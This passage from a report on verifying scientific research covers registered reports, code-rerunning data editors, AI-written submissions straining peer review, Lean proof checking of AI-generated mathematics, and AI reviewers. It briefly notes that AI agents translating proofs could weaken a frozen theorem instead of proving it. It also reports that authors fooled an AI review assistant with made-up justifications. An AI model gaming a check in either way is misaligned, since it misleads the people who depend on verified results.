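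The extra work of meeting this standard falls on authors. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, a study needs about five times as many participants at the stricter threshold as at the 5% level. Research groups had to pool their samples, and for a long time they found little. As late as 2015, *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* reported that genome-wide studies had not clearly identified any genetic variants linked to depression. Larger studies have since found dozens to hundreds of such locations in the genome, each with a very small effect, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review.

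In 2019 Border and colleagues used the new approach to test 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in a large sample, and found little evidence that their variants affected it. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes this result and reports its own candidate-gene study, which found no significant associations.

The threshold was only one cause of the improvement. Cheap genotyping also made large studies possible. Candidate genes would have remained a poor guide to depression under any threshold, and a very small p-value doesn't protect against systematic errors, such as comparing patients and healthy people of different ancestry. Researchers also kept using the old approach. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers recent studies, some published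 as late as 2019.

### Accepting papers before the results

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the authors collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The cancer biology replications were done this way. The idea is older than the replication crisis. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes a version that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced in the mid-1970s.

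*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

If researchers honestly reported every test, the share of positive results could hardly be as high as 96%. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, s the power and f the false-positive rate, the expected share of positive results is πs + (1 − π)f. With f at 5%, a 96% success rate would require a power of at least 96% even if every hypothesis were true. The registered reports' 44% is easier to believe because it could result, for instance, from 80% power and about half the hypotheses being true.

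The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Authors choose the format and may prefer it for replications or for ideas they doubt. Scheel and colleagues therefore describe reduced bias as a plausible factor, but not the only possible explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Positive result rates in psychology*, found its ordinary papers by searching for variations of the phrase "test the hypothesis", so those papers may not represent all of psychology.

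Registered reports demand more of authors, who have to wait for reviewers before they can start, and of reviewers, who read the work twice. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity, which is some evidence against the concern that the format favours safe, dull studies.

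With preregistration alone, authors file a dated plan, but no journal has to approve it or promise to publish the results. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons of preregistered and ordinary papers. The share of positive results was 64% in preregistered papers against 79% in ordinary ones in the first comparison, and 48% against 66% in the second. These gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points are much smaller than the 52 points for registered reports, even though both preregistered groups included some registered reports. The studies sampled different papers, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the journal's early commitment matters more than having a plan.

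Preregistering a plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the paper. In November 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that preregistration, large samples and open methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86%, a figure cited in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The authors included prominent advocates of these practices. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, partly because the authors had wrongly stated that their main analyses were preregistered.

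The critics Bak-Coleman and Devezer write in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project's files show it originally set out to test a different idea, that merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The data did not support that idea, and the team put most of those results in the supplement. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that the original reviewers had complained about missing details of the pilot studies. The journal published the paper anyway, and its later investigation took more than seven months.

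The retraction removes one piece of evidence that the practices raise replicability, but it doesn't show that they fail. Scheel and colleagues' comparison can't replace that evidence, because a lower share of positive results doesn't show how many of those results would replicate.

### Rerunning economists' code

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. Under the *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance*, these journals publish a paper only if the authors clearly document their data and code and other researchers can access them. Before final acceptance, Vilhuber's team reruns the code and checks whether it produces the results in the manuscript.

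Students do most of this work. The AEA Data Editor reports that 201 undergraduates have taken part, each with about 20 hours of training. The team handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each, so many authors have to fix something and resubmit. The association pays the students, and Cornell University contributes computing time and tuition waivers.

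*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 recent papers from 12 leading journals. All the journals require authors to share data and code, and most have a data editor. Replication teams, many of which formed at one-day events called replication games, worked on each paper for an average of 13 days. They reproduced the results 85% of the time. Earlier studies in economics had found much lower rates.

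Much of the gain probably comes from getting authors to share their files at all. At these journals, the share of papers with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came in the first year. The SCORE teams also succeeded far more often when authors had shared both data and code.

Rerunning code does not show that the code is right. Vilhuber (2022) warns that a set of files can be reproducible but wrong, and Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled treatments. When they made other reasonable analytical choices, 72% of the significant results remained significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, so the true figure may be lower. Brodeur and colleagues also think their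 results are probably an upper limit, because their sample comes from journals with strict rules and contains many papers that use public data.

### What the successful checks have in common

Each reform places a check before publication, and registration and registered reports place it before anyone knows the result. Before publication, the journal can still refuse the paper, so the author has a reason to cooperate. A data editor can ask for files before final acceptance, while a replication team has to persuade the original authors to find old ones. This moves much of the work of preparing the check from the checker to the author, who already has the information needed.

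The checker also has a simple comparison to make: the reported outcome against the registered one, a p-value against a fixed threshold, a paper against its approved plan, or a program's output against a printed table. An undergraduate can learn to rerun code, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof without human judgement. Finding every flaw in a manuscript is much harder, as the BMJ's tests with planted errors showed. A fixed test makes a refusal easier to defend, because the editor and the author can both see whether the paper passed.

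Registered reports also change the incentives in Smaldino and McElreath's model. When journals publish only positive results, the least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. If journals published every completed study, the least careful laboratory would publish 1.6 times as many (1.00/0.62), because false positives would no longer add to its total. Faster laboratories would still publish more, so reviewers would also need to insist on adequate methods when they approve a study's plan.

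These simple tests cover only part of what can go wrong. A registered trial can have a poor design, and code that runs can contain a serious mistake. A journal's rule also has less effect if authors can take a rejected paper to a journal without it, as they did with the late-registered trials.

Checking also needs continued funding. The AEA's data editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years, and cannot use current funding to support similar work at less prominent journals. Brodeur and colleagues note that few journals in economics and political science require data and code, and even fewer check whether the results can be reproduced.

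## What cheap AI-assisted writing does to the screening of papers

A data editor can compare a program's output with a printed table, but most editors have no such test when a manuscript arrives. They and their reviewers rely partly on screening signals, visible features such as polished prose or an ambitious scope that help them guess a paper's quality before they study it closely.

### Why effort used to be informative

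A feature works as a signal if strong authors can produce it more easily than weak authors, or gain more from it. Ma applies this idea to whole papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much expertise, data and revision that the difficulty filtered out many unreliable manuscripts.

Suppose 30 of every 100 manuscripts are sound, and 24 of the sound ones and 21 of the 70 unsound ones are well written. An editor who sends out only the well-written papers gives reviewers 45 to read, of which 53% are sound. Now suppose AI makes unsound papers as often well written as sound ones, so that 56 of the 70 are well written. Reviewers now have 80 papers to read, and only 30% are sound, the same share as in the whole pool. They must read nearly twice as many papers to find the same 24 sound ones.

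Some AI systems now produce whole papers. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that The AI Scientist generated papers for about $15 each and that FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

### More papers and less informative prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To infer who had used AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted later abstracts as AI-assisted if the wording resembled the rewrites. They then compared each author's output before and after the first such abstract with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the core AI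 fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

After authors adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. Across groups of researchers, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that much of the gain came from making it easier to write in English. Polished writing was therefore partly a sign of fluency, and screening may become fairer to good scientists who struggle with English if editors stop relying on polish.

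These figures don't establish that AI caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. The method can identify an adopter only when that person posts a paper, so it may tend to date adoption to productive periods. It also misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text.

The second part of the study tested whether complex writing was still associated with good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. Their rough measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have been published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers'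 scores for more than 7,200 submissions to ICLR in 2024.

An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could treat complex prose in them as a warning. Without that knowledge, the opposite relationships between complexity and quality in AI-assisted and other papers partly cancel out, so complex prose is a poor guide to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. But publication and review scores both reflect reviewers' opinions, not whether a paper was correct, and some reviewers may dislike the style. If the papers really were weak, reviewers were not fooled on average, and the main harm was the time they spent finding out.

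### What editors saw at one journal

Preprints don't show how editors screen submissions. For *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had access to the full records of the management journal *Organization Science*. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score how much AI writing each abstract contained, and found that papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all the growth. The table covers first submissions since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

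| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did about as well as those with little or none, but heavily AI-written papers did much worse. The last column somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 46 of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to reviewers had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because many were recent. If these 46 do as well as the other papers in that row that went to reviewers, the share invited to revise will rise from 3.2% to about 4.7%.

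The editors probably made most of these decisions without knowing that AI had written the text. They kept 329 of the 473 most heavily AI-written papers from going to reviewers, but had to spend their own time on them. Gartenberg and colleagues, who edit the journal, write that the people involved are getting tired.

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the amount of AI writing no longer predicted the decision. The poor results in the table may therefore reflect which authors rely heavily on AI, rather than AI making any particular author's paper worse.

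Authors' incentives also seem to matter. Many business schools reward publication in 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used since 2005 to rank schools. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 schools whose output in these journals had grown strongly after the ranking began with 48 similar schools where it had grown less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its AI-assisted submissions more. Growth in output measures a school's incentives only indirectly, but the result fits the idea that AI increases submissions most where employers count papers.

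The two studies interpret the Flesch score in opposite ways. Kusumegi and colleagues treat hard-to-read prose as a mark of sophistication, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. At the journal Gartenberg and colleagues studied, harder-to-read papers were rejected slightly more often, even after accounting for AI use. Dense prose may therefore never have been a useful signal at some journals. In both studies, AI-assisted text was harder to read, and neither study found that this helped authors.

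### When broad papers become cheap

Editors can use other signals, or change how closely reviewers examine different papers. Achim models how well this can work if an editor makes the best use of reviewers' time. The model's signal is scope, meaning how much a paper covers, for example how many analyses or datasets it contains.

Each researcher knows the quality of their own work, θ, but the editor doesn't. The editor announces a menu in which each scope x comes with a review depth r. The verified value, v(x, r, θ), is the scientific contribution that the review is expected to establish, and it is higher for better researchers. A researcher chooses the option with the highest value of

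v(x, r, θ) − c(x, θ; τ),

where c is the cost of producing the paper and τ is the state of production technology. As τ rises, adding scope becomes cheaper. The editor tries to establish as much verified value as possible in the hours that reviewers offer. Reviewers are volunteers, and they offer more hours when they expect an average hour of reviewing to establish more.

Suppose there are two types of researcher, weak (L) and strong (H). The editor wants strong researchers to write broad papers and weak ones to write narrow papers, with a different review for each. This works only if a weak researcher doesn't gain by writing the broad paper:

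v(x_H, r_H, θ_L) − v(x_L, r_L, θ_L) ≤ c(x_H, θ_L; τ) − c(x_L, θ_L; τ).

The left side is what the weak researcher would gain from getting the strong researcher's review. The right side is the extra effort of writing the broader paper, which AI reduces.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 50 strong and 50 weak researchers can submit papers to an editor, who reviews only those with a minimum number of analyses. A full review is worth 30 units of effort to a strong researcher but only 10 to a weak one, whose claims are less likely to survive it. Weak researchers therefore don't submit if the required analyses take them at least 10 units of effort. Reviewers spend 0.4 hours on each analysis.

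| Author's cost per analysis | Analyses needed to keep weak researchers out | Hours to review the 50 strong papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,000 |

Strong researchers spend 10 in every row, so they are no worse off, but reviewers have to do the extra work of checking all the additional analyses. Achim proves more generally that as production gets easier, preserving a fixed difference in reward between the two types eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

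The editor can instead discourage imitation by reviewing broad papers less deeply and narrow papers more deeply. But this moves reviewers' time from strong work to weak work, where it establishes less. The editor can also review all papers alike, without trying to separate strong work from weak.

Suppose the editor in the example does this and has 100 hours of reviewing available. Reviewers establish 3 units of verified value per hour on a strong paper and 1 on a weak one. When only strong researchers submitted, reviewers established 300 units in the 100 hours. If they split the same hours evenly between strong and weak papers, they establish 200. The average falls from 3 units per hour to 2, which makes reviewers less willing to help. If they offer hours in proportion to this average, the hours fall to about 67 and the total verified value falls to about 133. The fall from 200 to 133 would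 be smaller if review time had diminishing returns.

In Achim's model, technological progress can help until production becomes very easy, because it makes more good work worth doing. Past a certain threshold, further progress never increases the hours that reviewers offer or the knowledge they verify, and it may reduce both. The only limits on the editor's menu that still matter at that point are those that stop weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. Any menu that works with later technology would also have worked slightly earlier, when imitation was harder, and would have taken the same reviewer time, so the earlier editor could have done at least as well.

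The decline may stop once the editor treats everyone alike, as in the example. Under additional assumptions, the decline continues indefinitely, because giving the strongest researchers broader papers and lighter reviews still saves enough time that the editor keeps treating them differently. The model has a fixed number of researchers, so its results don't depend on the feedback loop between submissions and review noise that Bergstrom and Gross describe.

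### Why hidden quality matters

The result depends on the editor being unable to see a paper's quality. An editor who could see it would assign each paper the right review directly, and a weak researcher would gain nothing by adding analyses. Achim shows that making papers easier to produce would then never reduce reviewers' hours or verified knowledge, and could increase both. In the example, the editor would turn away the weak papers and the total would stay at 300.

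Real editors can see some of a paper's quality. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected about 70% of heavily AI-written papers without consulting reviewers, so the problem may be less severe there than in Achim's model. But they had to read the papers first, whereas the editor in the model sees a paper's scope without any effort.

Achim also assumes that AI makes papers cheaper to produce without making them cheaper to review. The model doesn't specify where the threshold lies, so we can't use it to tell whether any field has passed that point. Kusumegi and colleagues' results offer only indirect support, because they measured prose, not scope. In the model, a fall in verified knowledge doesn't necessarily leave society worse off, because researchers also save time and money producing papers.

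### Remedies and their drawbacks

In Achim's model, reducing the time reviewers need for a given depth of review helps, and reviewers respond by offering at least as many hours as before. Automated checks of code or calculations could save this time, and AI reviewers might too if they are accurate enough. The benefit is smaller if a tool speeds up only the easy checks, or if weak authors can run it themselves and revise until their papers pass.

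Authors could also make their papers easier to check. Ma proposes that they add a "blueprint" to each paper, a map linking its claims to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind them, so that each reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the argument. So far Ma has built only a prototype. AI could probably produce a convincing blueprint even for a weak paper, so blueprints might make checking faster without making effort a sign of quality again.

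Better preliminary screening would let editors judge quality without demanding extra scope, but in the model it has to use information that authors can't manipulate. An author's reputation and institution are hard to fake, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely on them more as other signals fail. That would disadvantage unknown authors and could undo AI's benefit to researchers who don't write easily in English.

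Submission fees can replace the cost that AI has removed. In the example, when each analysis costs 0.5 and the editor requires five analyses, a weak researcher gains 7.5 from a full review and a strong one gains 27.5. A fee between 7.5 and 27.5 keeps weak researchers out and restores the original outcome. If the editor also wants to review narrow papers, the fee has to rise with scope, because authors have no reason to submit a narrow paper if the fee is flat.

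In practice, journal fees are usually flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Real researchers differ in wealth as well as quality, so a fee high enough to discourage weak papers would exclude some good researchers who lack funding.

Achim also considers a market in which researchers pay for the reviewer time they use. In that market, making papers easier to produce never reduces the total benefit net of costs, because authors no longer get reviewers' time for free. But journals would have to pay for careful reviewing, and paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care.

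### Whether checking limits research more widely

Achim presents the model as a formal version of a broader economic argument, applied to science. The argument is that AI makes any work with measurable results very cheap, while the cost of checking it still depends on scarce human time and attention, so verification becomes the limit on economic growth.

Some evidence from laboratories points in this direction. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. Achim cites another result from the survey, that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. For someone who saved seven hours, that would be more than an hour and three-quarters. Anyone who spends less time checking than they save still gains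 time, and authors who check their own work may leave fewer mistakes for reviewers.

Nearly half of the scientists in the survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how easy hypotheses have become to generate. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent, Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. A laboratory that didn't already know the answer would still have had to test that explanation.

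The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the tools the survey asks about. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, instead analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. This figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat, so the true share could be higher.

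A growing backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that testing hasn't kept up with ideas in some laboratories, but it doesn't show that verification limits scientific progress overall, let alone economic growth. Some of the hypotheses may not be worth testing, and others may be waiting for equipment or money rather than for someone to check a finished result. To support the broader argument, researchers would need to measure how the cost of checking has changed in different industries and whether firms with cheaper checking have grown faster as they adopted AI.

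## Using machines to check research

The argument that verification will limit research depends on checking remaining laborious. Checking some kinds of claims now takes very little effort, a recent change that has gone furthest in mathematics.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user defines an even number as twice some whole number, takes two even numbers, 2a and 2b, and states that their sum is twice a + b. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, then confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) follows from rules of arithmetic already in Lean's library. A research proof may have hundreds of thousands of lines, but the kernel checks every step in the same way.

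A formal proof either compiles or it doesn't, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that a proof checker's kernel establishes a statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions used. An author could assume the hardest step instead of proving it, so readers still have to check the assumptions. Proof checkers also let people divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026).

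Until recently, translating a proof into this form took far longer than reviewing it. Lee describes a project that the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a proof he wanted to be sure of. It took more than 20 people until July 2022 to finish. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took ten years.

AI agents now do most of this work. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes translating a 145-page paper into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours, using $200 subscriptions to commercial AI systems. One agent first maps the proof as a graph of statements that depend on each other. It writes the most important statements in Lean and freezes them so that other agents can't make a theorem easier instead of proving it. Cheap models then write most of the code. They get about 80% of it right, which is good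 enough because Lean's kernel rejects the mistakes and stronger models fix them.

### The proofs of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, a formal proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

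People had to check the rest by reading. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. Manuscripts can be harder to check when they depend on each other. The model's 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, so a reader has to check those too.

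Some of the unformalised papers were too vague to check. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were far from being proofs that a person could verify. An algebraic topologist complained that mathematicians now had to either check everything or concede that all the conjectures had been proved. OpenAI itself warned that some of the unformalised results "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

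The proofs in the release that have Lean certificates were already verified when they came out. One company produced the rest in a single day, and it is more than the relevant experts could read in months.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal theorem matches the one in the paper. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. Another misstates the claim in a way that makes it trivially true. The first mistake is less dangerous because the resulting statement is false and can't be proved. The trivial version has a valid proof, and a later author might cite it as the real theorem. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of one AI system's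 translations changed the original meaning in some way.

Newer systems seem to do better. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 papers, and four experts compared its formal statements with the originals, with two experts examining each paper. They judged 473 of 494 statements faithful (95.7%). The 21 unfaithful ones came from seven of the 20 papers, and all 21 belonged to proofs that Lean had accepted.

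Reading statements is still much less work than reading proofs. For the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. One paper in the October release proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved, which Leech and colleagues say leaves little room for rigging. A statement that introduces many new definitions takes longer to check, because any of them could contain an error.

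Johan Commelin, who directs the group that maintains Lean's main library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts have to do this reading. He said some of OpenAI's formal statements appeared to be weaker than the papers' claims or to cover only part of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. Engineers who prove that software is correct have the same problem. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many rounds of work to make the formal specification match what they wanted the software to do.

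### Whether anyone understands the proof

A correct proof can also be nearly impossible to follow. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet.

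The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It had irrelevant citations, and its claims about one key component were so scattered that she had to ask an AI model to combine them. She also found a completely new recursive construction in the paper and thought there was a lot to learn from it.

A month before the release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook.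 The signatories fear that rushed announcements of AI solutions leave no time for this, and that the ideas will never become part of mathematics without people willing to develop them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could work through AI proofs in the same way.

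Neither side disputes that a certificate can show that a theorem is true. That is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but not for someone who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem. Formalising a proof by hand used to help with this because the work was slow enough to make people look for a simpler proof. Lee's team, for example, found a more direct argument while translating a proof about sphere packing because the original would have taken so long to translate. People have less reason to look for a simpler proof when agents do the translation.

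### Rerunning code and data

Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent to compiling a proof is rerunning an analysis. In 2024 Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton released CORE-Bench, a set of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An AI agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the results. In the hardest version, it also has to install the necessary software and work out how to run the code. The best agent initially solved 21% of the tasks in this version.

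In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a coding tool, scored 78% under automatic grading and 95% after people corrected results that the grader had wrongly marked as failures.

Data editors at economics journals pay students to check whether papers' results can be reproduced, and agents could make similar checks affordable for journals that can't pay students. But every paper in CORE-Bench came with code and data known to run. The SCORE teams usually couldn't get the authors' data, and even a better agent can't rerun an analysis without the files. If journals required authors to share them, agents could probably check reproducibility for nearly every computational paper.

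### AI systems as reviewers

Many claims can't be settled by a proof checker or a rerun, so someone has to read the manuscript and judge it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones, using 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for constructive reviews. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% had rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

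Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins in every area. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate. Because an AI judge may be biased toward AI writing, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

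This is good evidence that an author would now get more useful comments from the AI. It is weaker evidence about the false-acceptance rate, because a reviewer whose claims are usually correct may still have missed other faults. The human reviewers had also been told to help authors revise, and not to worry about whether a paper met a particular journal's standard.

Other studies give mixed results. King and Worthington cite two comparisons. In one, on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written. For *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each comment separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. These studies used different models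 and criteria, so the *BMJ Open* result doesn't contradict the others. It may mean that AI reviews are good on average but cover a narrower range of points.

There is also a trade-off between accuracy and completeness. On a test set of 78 papers, 95.5% of CMU Paper Reviewer's comments were good, compared with 57.6% for a rival tool, OpenAIReview. But CMU Paper Reviewer made 4.7 comments per paper, while OpenAIReview made 18.6. OpenAIReview therefore produced roughly 10.7 good comments per paper, compared with 4.5 from CMU Paper Reviewer, but it also produced about 8 bad ones for the author or editor to discard. An editor with little time would prefer CMU Paper Reviewer, while an author trying to find every fault before submission might prefer OpenAIReview.

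Scale is no longer a serious obstacle to AI review. At AAAI's 2026 conference, every paper sent for full review also got a clearly labelled AI review, which King and Worthington describe as the largest deployment so far. Human reviewers still assessed every paper, so this was not a test of what would happen without them.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replicating a finding can take years, and accurately predicting the result could save that time. DARPA's SCORE programme set out to build something like a credit score for research, but The New York Times reports that it has not succeeded. Hundreds of experts predicted the results of 132 replications with about 75% accuracy. The AI systems did better than chance but were too unreliable to use on their own.

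About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so guessing would be right about half the time. If experts examined 100 such papers and were right 75% of the time, whether or not a paper would replicate, they would endorse about 50, of which 12 or 13 would fail to replicate. That is too many for a policymaker choosing which findings to act on, but the experts' judgments would help a funder choose what to retest, since three-quarters of the papers they doubted would fail.

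SCORE began in 2019, and newer models may predict better. A fair test would need replications that finished after the model was trained, because a model trained on the published results can reproduce them. Even an accurate model would only detect features that tend to go with replicable findings, and authors could learn to imitate those features. The model's predictions would also provide no new evidence about the effect itself.

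### How authors and tools could defeat the checks

Authors can mislead AI reviewers as well as predictors, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, an AI assistant helped authors comply with the conference's checklist, but they could fool the assistant with made-up justifications. Paper mills have shown that people are easy to fool too. But human reviewers differ from one another, whereas a trick that works on a widely used model may work at every journal that uses it. Editors can reduce the risk by requiring the AI reviewer to point to evidence that a person or a program can check.

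Honest authors will also adapt to the checks. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) separates integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. Integrity filtering, which current AI does well, looks for basic failures such as plagiarism, fake citations or results that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. Epistemic filtering ranks papers by supposed signs of quality, such as preregistration or results that stay the same under many analyses.

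Hullman argues that these signs are unreliable as general tests. A result may hold across many datasets because they all share the same flaw. If journals reward stability anyway, authors will supply more of it. Economics papers now report about 50 alternative analyses. In a model by Fishman and Sekeres that Hullman cites, they would need about 7,000 to give the same protection once AI makes it easy to search for a favourable one. Work on theory, which is harder to score, would get less attention. Hullman doesn't want to ban AI review, but thinks developers should state what each signal is supposed to show, under what assumptions, and how it should affect a decision.

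When authors tailor their work to pass an automated check, the harm depends on what the check requires. Once people have agreed on a formal statement, an author can pass Lean's check only by proving it. To pass a rerun, an author has to share working code, which readers want anyway. But an author may be able to impress an AI reviewer just by describing the work differently.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, object to training AI reviewers to imitate human ones. In their model, R claims arrive in a given period, decisive evidence on each costs C, and reviewers have capacity B. The share of claims that reviewers can verify is

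q = min(1, B/(RC)).

Reviewers score the other papers on superficial signs, which adds an error. If r is the variance of this error divided by the variance of the papers' true value, then the correlation between score and true value is

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r).

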